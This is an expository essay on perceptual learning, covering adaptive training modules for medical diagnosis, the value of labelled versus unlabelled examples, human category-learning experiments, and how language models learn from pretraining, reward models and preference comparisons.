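The software uses the learner's accuracy and speed to schedule each diagnosis. It gives every diagnosis a priority score, updates the scores after each trial, and uses them to choose what to show next. Kellman, Krasne and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Adaptive Perceptual Learning and Signal Detection Theory in Skin Cancer Screening*, give the formula for a module that teaches ten types of skin lesion. With their settings, it is:

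priority = 0.1 × (N − 3) × [1.1 × (1 − α) × log(T ÷ 4) + 20 × α]

N is the number of trials since that type last appeared, T is the number of seconds the learner took to answer, and α is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose two types last appeared ten trials ago. If the learner got one wrong, its score is now 0.1 × 7 × 20 = 14. If the learner got the other right but took 12 seconds, its score is less than 1, so the type the learner got wrong will reappear first. After a quick correct answer, a type takes even longer to reappear.

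The electrocardiogram module stops showing a diagnosis once the learner gets three tracings of it right in a row, each within 15 seconds. The course ends when the learner has mastered every diagnosis.

If a rule counts only right answers, a learner who calls every image squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, will appear to have mastered that type. Kellman and colleagues therefore tried retiring a type only when the learner's d′ for it, a measure that also accounts for false alarms, was above 2.4 over its last eight appearances. Learners reached about the same accuracy with less practice. For part of the experiment, a programming error retired some types slightly too early, which may have shortened the course a little.

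### Gains from the modules

The modules produce large gains quickly. In *Training pattern recognition of skin lesion morphology, configuration, and distribution* (2015), Rimoin, Altieri and colleagues gave medical students a module on 12 basic forms of skin lesion, such as blisters and ulcers. In their first year, 79 students volunteered to take it, and they needed 121 trials and 17 minutes on average. A year later, the whole class had to take the module, so the researchers could compare students who had already taken it with those who had not. Every test used images that were not in the training.

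| Test | Took the module in first year | Did not take it in first year |
|---|---|---|
| First year, before the module | 66% | – |
| First year, after the module | 84% | – |
| Second year, before the module | 79% | 70% |
| Second year, after the module | 87% | 85% |

The students who had taken the module still led their classmates by nine points a year later, with no further teaching on the subject. They had volunteered, so they may have been keener on dermatology, but they did no better than their classmates on two other skin modules that were new to everyone. This makes talent or enthusiasm a less likely explanation for the lead.

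The electrocardiogram module had a less lasting effect on accuracy. It raised the average score of third-year medical students from 54% to 86% in an hour and a half of training, and that of emergency medicine residents from 76% to 90% in about 40 minutes. People who had taken the module a year earlier scored 67%, compared with 58% for people who had not. That difference is less than a third of the students' original gain, although Kellman and Krasne say that a substantial proportion of the improvement lasted at least a year. The gain in speed lasted better. People who had taken the module answered correctly within 15 seconds on 50% of trials, compared with 33% for the others.

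Nearly any course will raise a beginner's score, so comparisons with ordinary teaching matter more than gains alone. In *Training visual pattern recognition in ophthalmology*, Ahmad, Ashraf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 83 medical students to learn five optic nerve conditions from either a module or a narrated video lecture. The table shows how far each group scored above its starting point, in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread. Fluency in these modules means answering correctly within a time limit.

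| Gain since the first test | Module | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, straight afterwards | 2.94 | 2.32 |
| Fluency, straight afterwards | 3.39 | 1.06 |
| Accuracy, one month later | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Fluency, one month later | 1.16 | no reliable gain |

At first, students taught by lecture recognised the conditions nearly as accurately as those who studied labelled images, but much more slowly. After a month, both groups had lost most of their gain in accuracy.

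Kellman and colleagues found a bigger difference for skin cancer when they compared four versions of their module with 50 minutes of video lectures, using 100 undergraduates with no medical training. All four module groups improved far more than the lecture group, both immediately and a week later. But the test used the same format as the module, and half of its images could have appeared during training. They did not analyse the new images separately, so part of the difference may reflect practice with the format and memory for particular images.

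Aycock, Marker and Kellman (2021), in *Evaluating the Use of Supplemental Training Technologies in Dermatology Education*, tested skin modules with 207 students in three classes training as physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients in the United States. Each student took two or three modules, which lasted 9 to 44 minutes on average. Accuracy and fluency improved in every module, but the study had no control group, so we don't know whether an extra lecture would have worked as well. More than 80% of those who answered a survey agreed that the modules had improved their understanding. This is weak evidence, since most staff in Towler and colleagues' study also believed in a face-matching course that had not helped them.

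### Comparing cases that look alike

Seeing two confusable cases side by side may help learners notice the difference. Jacoby, Massey and Kellman (2024), in *Comparison Training Improves Perceptual Learning of Skin Cancer Diagnoses*, gave novices 40 minutes to learn ten types of skin lesion. One group saw the name of a type and chose which of two pictures showed it. A second group named the lesion in a single picture, and a third classified two types on each trial. The first group was the most accurate on new pictures, both immediately afterwards and a week later, even though the tests showed one picture at a time.

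The comparison group also completed many more trials in the 40 minutes, because choosing between two pictures is quicker than choosing from a list of names, so some of its advantage may have come from the number of examples. The third group also saw two pictures at a time but did no better than the second, so extra pictures on each trial were not enough by themselves. In a related dissertation, *Learning Through Comparisons*, Jacoby (2024) found that learners gained more on the type named in the question than on the type that served as the wrong answer. After comparison training, lesions of the same type also looked more alike to learners and lesions of different types looked less alike, which is the kind of change in perception that Gibson's theory would predict.

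An adaptive module can choose comparisons to suit each learner's mistakes. Jacoby, Massey and Kellman first tried this with students who were learning to recognise 22 strangers (*Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, 2024), and then with skin lesions (*Perceptual Learning in Dermatology*, 2025). In the skin lesion study, one group saw a side-by-side comparison whenever they repeatedly mistook one type for another. A second group saw about as many comparisons, but at fixed intervals and between random types. A third group saw none.

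The group whose comparisons matched their own confusions mastered the lesions fastest. They were also more accurate than the group with random comparisons, but not reliably more accurate than the group with none. Comparisons therefore helped only when they were matched in this way, and mainly by saving time.

### Deliberate practice or dense exposure?

The modules have no teacher, so Ericsson and Harwell would count them as purposeful practice at best. They have most other features of deliberate practice, since the learner has a clear goal, gets feedback on every attempt and spends more time on what they get wrong. Traboulsi, Hardin and colleagues (2019), in *Does self-modulated learning vs. algorithm-regulated learning of dermatology morphology affect learning efficiency*, call a similar course deliberate practice, but their definition requires only repetition with feedback, increasing difficulty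 and the aim of mastering a skill.

The modules also show learners many cases in a short time. Aycock's final-year students judged an average of 291 cases in 44 minutes in the skin cancer module, whereas a radiologist may see only a few cancers in a year of screening. Each trial takes seconds, and the learner gets little explanation and has no chance to revise an answer. The modules also reward speed and treat automatic performance as a sign of mastery, whereas Ericsson thinks this kind of performance stops people improving.

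Labelled exposure can work without being tailored to each learner, since Johnston and colleagues' students improved although they all got the same images in random order. Jacoby's 2025 experiment suggests that tailoring makes learning faster. Kellman and Krasne cite earlier work in which learners did better with adaptive scheduling than with random presentation.

Learners may be able to do some of this scheduling themselves. Traboulsi and colleagues randomly assigned medical students either to decide for themselves when to drop a case or to keep each case until they had answered it correctly enough times. The students who chose when to drop cases practised for 17 minutes on average, and the others for 34. A week later, the two groups scored 86% and 90% on a final test that used the same questions as the first test. Only ten students took the final test, which is far too few to show whether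 the extra practice helped.

### From test images to patients

Most participants in these experiments were students who knew little about the task, and beginners have the most to gain. A module that takes novices from 54% to 86% may do little for an experienced radiologist or for a chick sexer who needs to get from 95% to 99%. Residents gained 14 points from the electrocardiogram module, compared with 32 for third-year students, although the residents started with a higher score and so had less room to improve.

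Kellman holds patents on the method, founded Insight Learning Technology, which makes the modules, and co-wrote all the trials of them described here. Rimoin's and Aycock's papers disclose his role in the company. Kellman and Krasne's article reports no conflicts of interest, although its acknowledgements mention two patents. Similarly, one of Traboulsi's co-authors owns the website that students used. Other researchers, including Johnston, Chen and Sha with their colleagues, have confirmed that labelled medical images can teach beginners quickly. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* also lists studies that found rapid gains in radiology, dermatology and the examination of tissue and cells. But the studies by Johnston, Chen and Sha did not test Kellman's scheduling software, so the evidence for the software comes mainly from its developers.

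Johnston and colleagues point out that reading one image is only part of a diagnosis. A radiologist looks through a whole series of slices, finds the appendix without help, considers the patient's symptoms and checks for other diseases. Most appendixes radiologists see are normal, so a course in which half the cases are inflamed may teach people to expect appendicitis too often. Even without that bias, if 10 of 100 patients had appendicitis, a student with 72% accuracy would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 25 of the other 90.

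## How much labels and well-chosen examples are worth

The short courses differed in how many images learners saw, which ones they saw and what feedback they got. A problem small enough to solve exactly shows how much each of these can matter. Suppose counterfeit coins differ from genuine ones only in how sharp the design is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coins below some cut-off are counterfeit and the rest are genuine. A new clerk has to learn the cut-off from examples.

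### Finding a cut-off

In the simplest version, the clerk gets n correctly labelled coins scattered at random over the scale. The cut-off must lie between the sharpest counterfeit and the least sharp genuine coin, so the clerk guesses the midpoint.

To find the average error, imagine moving away from the true cut-off in both directions at the same speed. The nearest coin on each side is about 1/n away on average. When one side reaches its first coin, the other still has about 1/n to go, because coins further out are scattered as thinly as those nearby. The two distances therefore differ by about 1/n on average, and the midpoint is off by half of that:

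average error ≈ 1/(2n)

An error of 1% of the scale takes about 50 coins, and an error of 0.01% takes about 5,000.

Now suppose the clerk can choose which coins to send to the mint's laboratory for a label. The clerk starts with a coin at 0.5. If it is genuine, the cut-off lies below 0.5, and the next coin to send is one at 0.25. Each answer halves the stretch where the cut-off could be, so after n answers that stretch is 2⁻ⁿ long. A guess in the middle of it is off by at most half its length:

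largest error = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾

Six answers bring the error down to 0.8% or less, and 13 bring it down to 0.006% or less. The clerk who gets random coins needs many more because most of those coins fall where the answer is already clear. After 50 random coins, the uncertain stretch covers about 4% of the scale on average, so the clerk can learn from only about one new coin in 25.

In computer science, passive learning means learning from random labelled examples, and active learning means learning from examples the learner chooses. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes the cut-off problem as the standard case in which active learning needs exponentially fewer labels.

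A teacher who already knows the cut-off can do even better than the clerk, who has to search for it by halving the scale. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* that two coins are always enough, one just below the cut-off and one just above it. The closer together the coins are, the smaller the error.

### Taking the labels away

A clerk who handles thousands of coins and never gets a label may still learn something, depending on how the coins' sharpness is distributed. Suppose the forgers' worn die always produces a sharpness between 0.1 and 0.3, while genuine coins fall between 0.6 and 0.9. A few dozen coins will make the gap between the two ranges obvious. The clerk can then sort the coins into the right two piles without knowing which pile is which, and a single label is enough to identify both.

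But if the coins are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the clerk learns nothing about the cut-off from exposure alone, even after a million coins, because the spread is the same whether the cut-off is at 0.2 or 0.8.

Real categories often overlap, so even the best boundary misclassifies some examples. Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, analysed what labels add when a learner has unlimited unlabelled examples from two overlapping categories and only one pair of categories could have produced the mixture. The learner can then find the best boundary without labels, but has only an even chance of naming its two sides correctly.

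Suppose the best boundary misjudges 10% of coins. A clerk who has the names right will be wrong about 10% of coins, and one who has them reversed will be wrong about 90%. The first labelled coin has a 10% chance of lying on the wrong side of the boundary and misleading the clerk. The expected error with one label is therefore 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. With more labels, the clerk can go by the majority:

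| Labelled coins | Chance of naming the sides wrongly | Expected error on new coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 10.2% |

Castelli and Cover proved that the error above the unavoidable 10% shrinks exponentially as the number of labels grows. A few labels help this much only because the learner has already located the boundary from unlabelled examples. AI developers similarly train a language model on a huge collection of unlabelled text and then on far fewer labelled examples.

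The calculation also assumes that the clusters match the categories. If the coins form a shiny cluster and a dull cluster because some owners polish their money, exposure will lead the clerk to separate polished coins from unpolished ones, which has nothing to do with forgery.

### Wrong labels, many features and rare fakes

A single wrong label can ruin a search by halving, because the clerk then keeps searching in the wrong half. If the laboratory is wrong 5% of the time, there is a 26% chance that at least one of six answers is wrong.

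Castro, Kalish and colleagues, in *Human Active Learning*, describe a remedy in which the learner keeps a probability for every possible position of the cut-off and always asks about the point where the cut-off is equally likely to be on either side. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the laboratory says that the coin at 0.5 is genuine. The learner now gives the lower half of the scale a 90% probability of containing the cut-off, not 100%, and asks next about a coin at 0.28 instead of 0.25. The method still beats random examples, but it needs more labels as they become less reliable. Under the guarantee that Castro and colleagues cite, the error halves about every 6 answers if 10% of labels are wrong, and about every 140 if 40% are wrong.

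Real coins, chicks and moles also differ in many ways at once. *Interactive Machine Learning* explains that the number of random labelled examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the possible rules are. The VC dimension is 1 for a cut-off on one scale and 100 for a boundary that weighs up 99 features, so learning the boundary may take about 100 times as many examples.

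Zhu and colleagues show that a teacher could still convey that boundary with two examples if the learner always draws it exactly halfway between them. People are unlikely to learn this way. Two birds may differ in 99 features, and a beginner who sees only those two can't tell which differences matter.

Rare categories cause a different problem. Suppose all the counterfeits come from one die and have a sharpness between 0.6000 and 0.6001. Halving can't begin until the clerk finds one, because each "genuine" label rules out hardly any positions. If coins are spread evenly over the scale, finding one takes 10,000 random coins on average. About 20 well-chosen coins per edge would then locate each edge to within a hundredth of the band's width. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes a method for a similar problem that first checks a batch of labels and, if all are negative, concludes that there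 are no targets. That conclusion would be right for about 99.99% of coins but would miss every counterfeit. A teacher can end the search by showing the clerk one counterfeit, just as an album could show chick sexers the rare types.

Halving also depends on the clerk knowing that sharpness is the feature to look at. Beginners often don't know what to look at, so they can't tell which examples would be informative, and someone else has to choose for them. To choose well, the teacher needs to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that pulls every estimate towards zero. If the true value is 2 and the learner's estimate is half of whatever it sees, an accurate example teaches it 1, so the teacher has to show it 4. Teachers of people can exaggerate too. Ransom and Goldstone (2024), in *Perceptual Learning*, include starting with caricatures in their list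 of ways to teach categories that look very similar, and Talbot and colleagues did something like this when they enlarged the wing spots on moths.

### Students and alien eggs

Castro and colleagues gave the cut-off problem to 33 students. Eggs on a screen ranged from spiky (0) to smooth (1), and students had to find the shape at which the eggs switched from mostly hatching snakes to mostly hatching birds. Thirteen students saw random eggs, 14 chose each egg with a mouse wheel, and six watched eggs that a computer chose by the probability method. Each student did five sessions of 45 eggs, in which between 0% and 40% of the outcomes were misleading.

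Students who chose their own eggs found the border faster than those who saw random ones, as long as few outcomes were misleading. When 40% of outcomes were misleading, the two groups did about equally well. The next table shows how many eggs it took to halve the error, calculated from the researchers' learning rates.

| Misleading outcomes | Students choosing their own eggs | Guarantee for the computer method |
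|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 2 |
| 5% | 17 | 4 |
| 10% | 19 | 6 |
| 20% | 23 | 13 |
| 40% | about 140 | about 140 |

The guarantee is cautious, since plain halving needs only one egg when every outcome is reliable. The students' progress was slow partly because people could only just notice a difference of 0.06 between two eggs. Four well-chosen eggs can bring the error down to about 0.03, so further choices could add little. The screen also went back to the same starting egg after every three choices, so students had to remember the shape they had reached.

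Students who saw random eggs also did worse than the theory predicted. Their error fell more slowly than 1/n, and they did not reliably improve when 10% or 20% of outcomes were misleading.

The six students who watched the computer's choices did best when many outcomes were misleading, but nearly all of them had noticed that its eggs were closing in on the border and guessed that the border was at the latest egg. Castro and colleagues doubt that they learned the border. In this problem, people gain from choosing their own examples, but much less than a machine does, perhaps partly because of which examples they choose. Markant, Settles and Gureckis conclude in *Self-Directed Learning Favors Local, Rather Than Global, Uncertainty* that people tend to ask about whatever is unclear at one border, even if another question would resolve more uncertainty overall.

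### Sorting without being told

The calculation suggests that learners can find a boundary from exposure alone when there is a gap between the categories, but people often miss the gap. *Demystifying unsupervised learning*, a review by Bröker, Holt and colleagues, reports laboratory studies in which people learn without feedback. They can discover categories that differ in one feature. But in a 1999 study by Ashby, Queller and Berretty, people who got no feedback could not learn categories that depended on two features together, and tended to sort by just one.

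People who sort by one feature when the groups depend on two can be right often enough not to notice their mistake. Suppose lines vary evenly in length and slant, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a line belongs to group A if its length is greater than its slant. Someone who puts every line longer than 0.5 in group A will be right 75% of the time. Without labels, they can't tell that the other 25% are wrong.

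Ell and Ashby (2011), in *The impact of category separation on unsupervised categorization*, found that people given no labels can fail to learn two groups even when one feature is enough to tell them apart. They kept the groups as far apart as in earlier, successful experiments but let the examples within each group vary more on that feature. People did poorly, and many never identified the feature. A clustering program would have found this easy, so people gain less from unlabelled examples than the calculation suggests. It can also be hard to tell whether people in these experiments learned anything. *Constructing concepts without feedback* notes that someone who sorts by one feature from the first trial may be following an existing preference.

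### Feedback in visual training

In the cut-off problem, labels show the learner where the boundary is, but in much perceptual training the learner already knows the rule and has trouble seeing the difference. Herzog and Fahle (1997), in *The role of feedback in learning a vernier discrimination task*, had 49 people judge whether one of two line segments was shifted slightly to the left or right of the other. Each person completed seven or eight blocks of 80 judgements, with one kind of feedback throughout, according to *Modeling trial by trial and block feedback in perceptual learning* (Liu, Dosher and Lu, 2014).

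| Feedback | Did the group improve? |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong after every judgement | Yes |
| Right or wrong after half the judgements | Yes |
| Percentage correct after each block | Yes |
| None | Not on average |
| A false score of about 65% after each block | No |
| Random "right" or "wrong" after each judgement | No |

A single score after 80 judgements helped people about as much as 80 separate corrections, even though they couldn't tell from it which judgements were wrong. With only about eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result shows that feedback can do more than supply labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback drift towards one answer, and that a score helps them keep their answers balanced. Herzog and Fahle themselves propose that the score changes how fast people learn. Liu and colleagues' computer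 model fits the pattern of results well, but they adjusted 11 of its settings to fit 55 data points, so the good fit is weak evidence that people learn in the same way.

Among people who got no feedback, some improved as much as those who got full feedback, some went up and down, and others got much worse. The difficulty of the task may be one reason. In earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues, people improved with or without feedback when the task was easy enough for them to get 85% of answers right during training. When they got only 65% right, they needed feedback to improve, unless easy trials were mixed in with the hard ones.

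Bröker and colleagues' explanation is that people who get no feedback learn from their own answers as if those were correct. They improve if most of their answers are right, but if most are wrong, the errors become habits. A clerk who puts the cut-off at 0.4 when it is really 0.6 will accept every coin between the two and feel more certain each time. Another 100,000 coins won't correct the mistake, because the clerk's answers always agree with the clerk's rule. Some evidence fits this explanation less well. Bröker and colleagues acknowledge that breaking up study with tests consistently helps people learn, and that a meta-analysis found tests without feedback about as useful as tests with it.

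### A few labels among many examples

Most people learn everyday categories from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Humans Perform Semi-Supervised Classification Too* (Zhu, Rogers and colleagues, 2007) imitated this by showing people one or two labelled examples and then many unlabelled ones. People took account of how the unlabelled examples were spread, much as a statistical model would. In this and similar experiments, people who had learned a cut-off on one scale moved it when the unlabelled examples suggested that the border lay elsewhere.

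Results with two features are mixed. Bröker and colleagues cite *Sparse category labels obstruct generalization of category membership* (McDonnell, Jew and Gureckis, 2012) as one of the studies in which extra unlabelled examples did not improve people's sorting. In *Semi-supervised learning is observed in a speeded but not an unspeeded 2D...*, Rogers, Kalish and colleagues (2010) found a benefit only when people had to answer quickly.

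Bröker, Love and Dayan (2022), in *When unsupervised training benefits category learning*, argue that the same unlabelled examples can help one person and harm another. To tell sheep from goats, for example, most people go by woolliness, which is usually right but fails for woolly goats. The tail is a reliable sign because it points up in goats and down in sheep. Few adults have noticed this, though they have seen many of these animals, mostly without anyone naming them.

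The researchers built an artificial version of this problem, with an obvious feature that usually gave the right answer and subtle ones that always did. People got feedback for a fixed number of trials and then continued without it. Those who had already found the subtle features benefited from the unlabelled trials, while those still relying on the obvious one tended to get worse at the cases where it misled them. The researchers did not control who found the subtle features before the feedback stopped. The people who did were faster learners, which may be why they kept improving.

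*Sparse labels, no problems* describes an experiment that controlled the timing of labels more directly. LaTourrette and Waxman showed two-year-olds six objects of the same kind. Children who heard a name for the first two learned the category as well as children who heard a name for all six, but children who heard a name for only the last two did not learn it. The first-two and last-two groups heard the same number of names, so the names seem to have helped only when they came early enough to guide how the children looked at the remaining objects.

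## How AI models learn to judge

Developers train large language models on trillions of words, whereas someone who read or heard 30,000 words a day for 50 years would take in about 550 million. People often credit the models' abilities to this number of examples, as popular writers do with chick sexing. But years of comparing faces did little to improve the judgement of passport officers, who rarely found out when they had accepted an impostor. If models learn as people do, they should also need correction, and their judgement should depend on the information in that correction.

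### Correcting every word

Language models get a great deal of correction in pretraining, the first stage of their training. The training software splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software then looks up which token the writer actually used and calculates a penalty, called the loss:

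loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 20% it is 1.61, and at 1% it is 4.61. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that reduces the loss. A text of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 corrected guesses.

During pretraining, a model predicts each token and gets immediate feedback, because the actual next token is the right answer. Although researchers usually call this text unlabelled, it gives the model feedback on every prediction, which no radiologist gets on every judgement.

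However, the correction depends only on what came next in the text, not on whether it was true. Suppose 100 texts discuss whether people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and 60 of them wrongly state that they can. The model's average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when it gives the false statement a probability of 60%. If it gave the false statement only 5%, it would be closer to the truth about the Wall, but its average loss would rise to 1.82.

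Pretraining can still teach a model a lot about quality. The training texts include book reviews, marked essays and arguments between experts, and a model can't predict a good critic's next sentence without picking up some of what good critics notice. But it also learns to predict bad critics, and the loss doesn't favour the good ones. The model is like the clerk in Castelli and Cover's analysis, who has sorted the coins into two piles without knowing which pile is counterfeit. A few labels could then be very useful.

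### Learning from compared answers

Developers often supply those labels as comparisons. A person reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces a single number instead of probabilities for the next token.

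If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, the reward model's estimate of the chance that people prefer A is:

chance that A is preferred = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is calculated as in pretraining, but from the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is then −ln(0.73) = 0.31 if the person chose A, and −ln(0.27) = 1.31 if they chose B.

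| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that A is preferred | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The software adjusts the two scores more strongly the less likely the model rated the label. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the strength of the adjustment is 0.27 when the person chose A and 0.73 when the person chose B. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore changes the model most, which helps if the label is right and does harm if it is wrong.

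People often disagree about which answer is better. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the loss is smallest when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's, because that gap corresponds to a 60% chance that a person prefers A. The gap therefore shows both which answer most people prefer and how divided they are.

Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so scores of 101 and 100 mean the same as 1 and 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the zero point is therefore arbitrary for each question. A poem with a score of 4 isn't necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 2. If the worse answer in the training pairs is always obviously bad, the model may learn only crude preferences, such as favoring a certain format. If the two answers are very similar, people's choices become unreliable.

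### More comparisons

Developers use the reward model's scores to improve a language model. They can generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train the language model to write answers that score well. Developers can take either method too far, because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. The harder they optimize for the score, the more of the top answers are ones the reward model scores too highly.

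Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much the number of comparisons limits the gain from choosing answers with a reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, used them to choose among new answers, and measured with the large model how much better the chosen answers were. The gain grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

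This result follows because a set of M comparisons can cover at most 2M different answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 × ln(2M)) standard deviations above the average. That ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as many comparisons raises it by only 38%, even if every comparison is relevant to the question. The calculation assumes that nobody uses information about the answers' quality to choose the pairs.

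Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used many more real human choices in *WorldPM*. They turned users' votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, into about 15 million comparisons and trained models of three sizes, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The benefit of more comparisons depended on what the test measured.

| What the test required | Effect of more comparisons |
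|---|---|
| Rejecting answers with planted errors or answers that were off topic | Models of every size improved steadily |
| Recognising correct answers in subjects such as maths and coding | The largest model improved on all the tests, the smallest on none |
| Agreeing with the preferences of particular people or of GPT-4, an AI model | No steady improvement at any size |

The model began with a shortcut, favoring the longer answer, which voters had preferred in most of the pairs. Early in training, it correctly judged 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. As training continued, its accuracy on the first kind held steady and its accuracy on the second rose slowly. In Bröker and colleagues' experiment, people who relied on a similar shortcut tended to get worse at the exceptions once the feedback stopped,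 whereas the model kept getting corrections and gradually learned the exceptions.

Preferences for style may also explain why the models didn't get better at matching individual tastes. As training continued, they chose shorter answers, but some of the judges in the tests liked long ones. Adjusting for length and formatting revealed an advantage for the largest model, but more training data still didn't help.

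### Better comparisons

The source of the comparisons also mattered. Wang and colleagues trained the same model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites, and it scored 76.7% on one standard test with pairs from Stack Exchange, 66.1% with Quora and 59.5% with Reddit.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that quality matters. The researchers collected 40 million compared pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. In an experiment with an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs made the model no better than the starting model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only about 290,000 pairs from the final set, beat the best earlier public reward model, which had 70 billion.

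They also tested what makes a human label useful. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several tests, and added pairs that people had labelled in different ways.

| How people labelled the added pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added pairs | 71.0 |
| They saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| They also saw notes on what a good answer would need | 72.1 |
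| They also followed a checking procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

The three sets of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for reasons unrelated to the labelling, so labels based on reading alone may not have helped. The checking procedure clearly helped. It required people to look up factual claims and have an AI tool run any code, so their labels were based on more than an impression. Labels from AI models alone raised the score by only 0.1. AI models gave better labels when they were shown similar examples that people had already checked.

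Liu, Zeng and colleagues also chose new pairs to target the model's weaknesses. For each checked pair that the model got wrong, their software looked for eight similar pairs. For a pair it got right, the software looked for fewer, and fewer still when the model was more confident: four if it had given the right answer a 60% probability, and one if it had given 90%. The main experiments varied the labelling but not this way of choosing pairs, so they don't show how much it helped. Kellman's modules for medical students similarly repeat the types of case that a student gets wrong.

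Wrong labels were useful once the researchers had identified them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, reversed the labels and added them to the training data. Their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

This work also suggests that reward models can get better at predicting personal preferences. On a test of choices by real chatbot users, the new 8-billion-parameter model was right 77% of the time, compared with 62% for the team's earlier model of the same size. Stack Exchange voters may have wanted different things from the people whose preferences Wang and colleagues tested against.

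### Predicting which research will matter

Scientists often judge an idea long before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to do this with 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had received many more citations. The model read the title and abstract of each, wrote out its reasoning and chose a paper. Its reward was 1 if it chose the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

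| Test of the 30-billion-parameter model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025, after the training papers | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer reviewers' scores instead of citations | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

The model saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. Tossing a coin for every answer would score 25%, and always choosing the paper shown first would score 0%. The scores before training were well above guessing, but the smallest model in the study started at 5.3%, probably because it often chose by position.

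Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the training data doubled, so each further gain needed many more examples. But GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model without this special training, scored 81.6% on the same 1,000-pair test. The difference between its score and the trained model's could be due to chance, so there are other ways to reach this level.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a fashionable topic or famous authors can attract them. The model's gains persisted when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same scientist, which makes fame a less likely explanation.

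Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations arrive years after someone has to decide whether to pursue an idea. They instead labelled each study with one of four tiers, based on the standing of the journal that published it. For each of eight social sciences, they trained models on about 2,100 to 5,600 short research pitches labelled this way. The pitches gave the research question and theory but no methods or results. In management research, they also tested people and other AI models on 120 new pitches.

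| Who or what judged the pitches | Share placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading AI models of March 2026, on average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of the editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on 4,479 labelled pitches | 59.2% |

The majority vote leaves out 31 pitches on which the experts tied. Neither career stage nor confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted a person's accuracy.

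Three of the leading AI models had nonetheless learned something about research quality from their reading. Gong and colleagues report that when these models judged pitches in pairs, they picked the one from the better journal 74% to 79% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They could tell better pitches from worse ones but could not place the borders between tiers. Six of the 11 models never put a pitch in the lowest tier. Similarly, two radiologists can be equally skilled at recognising cancer but have different thresholds for recalling women. Training on labelled pitches raised another model's accuracy on pairs from 76.0% to 84.3%, so the labels improved its ranking as well as its thresholds.

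The comparison with the editors is not quite fair, because the model had seen thousands of corrected examples in the format of the test and the editors had seen none. Editors also normally read a study's methods and results, which influence where it is published. The trained models also depended partly on the wording of the pitches. When the researchers shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, a large model's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2% and a small one's from 57.5% to 33.3%.

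Gong and colleagues also trained a model to reason in writing before answering, rewarding it for correct answers. It reached only 40.3%. They suggest that this kind of judgement is easier to learn from examples than through explicit reasoning, which would fit Kellman and Massey's view of human perceptual learning. But Tong and colleagues' models learned well with written reasoning, using about 160 times as many examples, so the amount of data or the training method may explain the difference.

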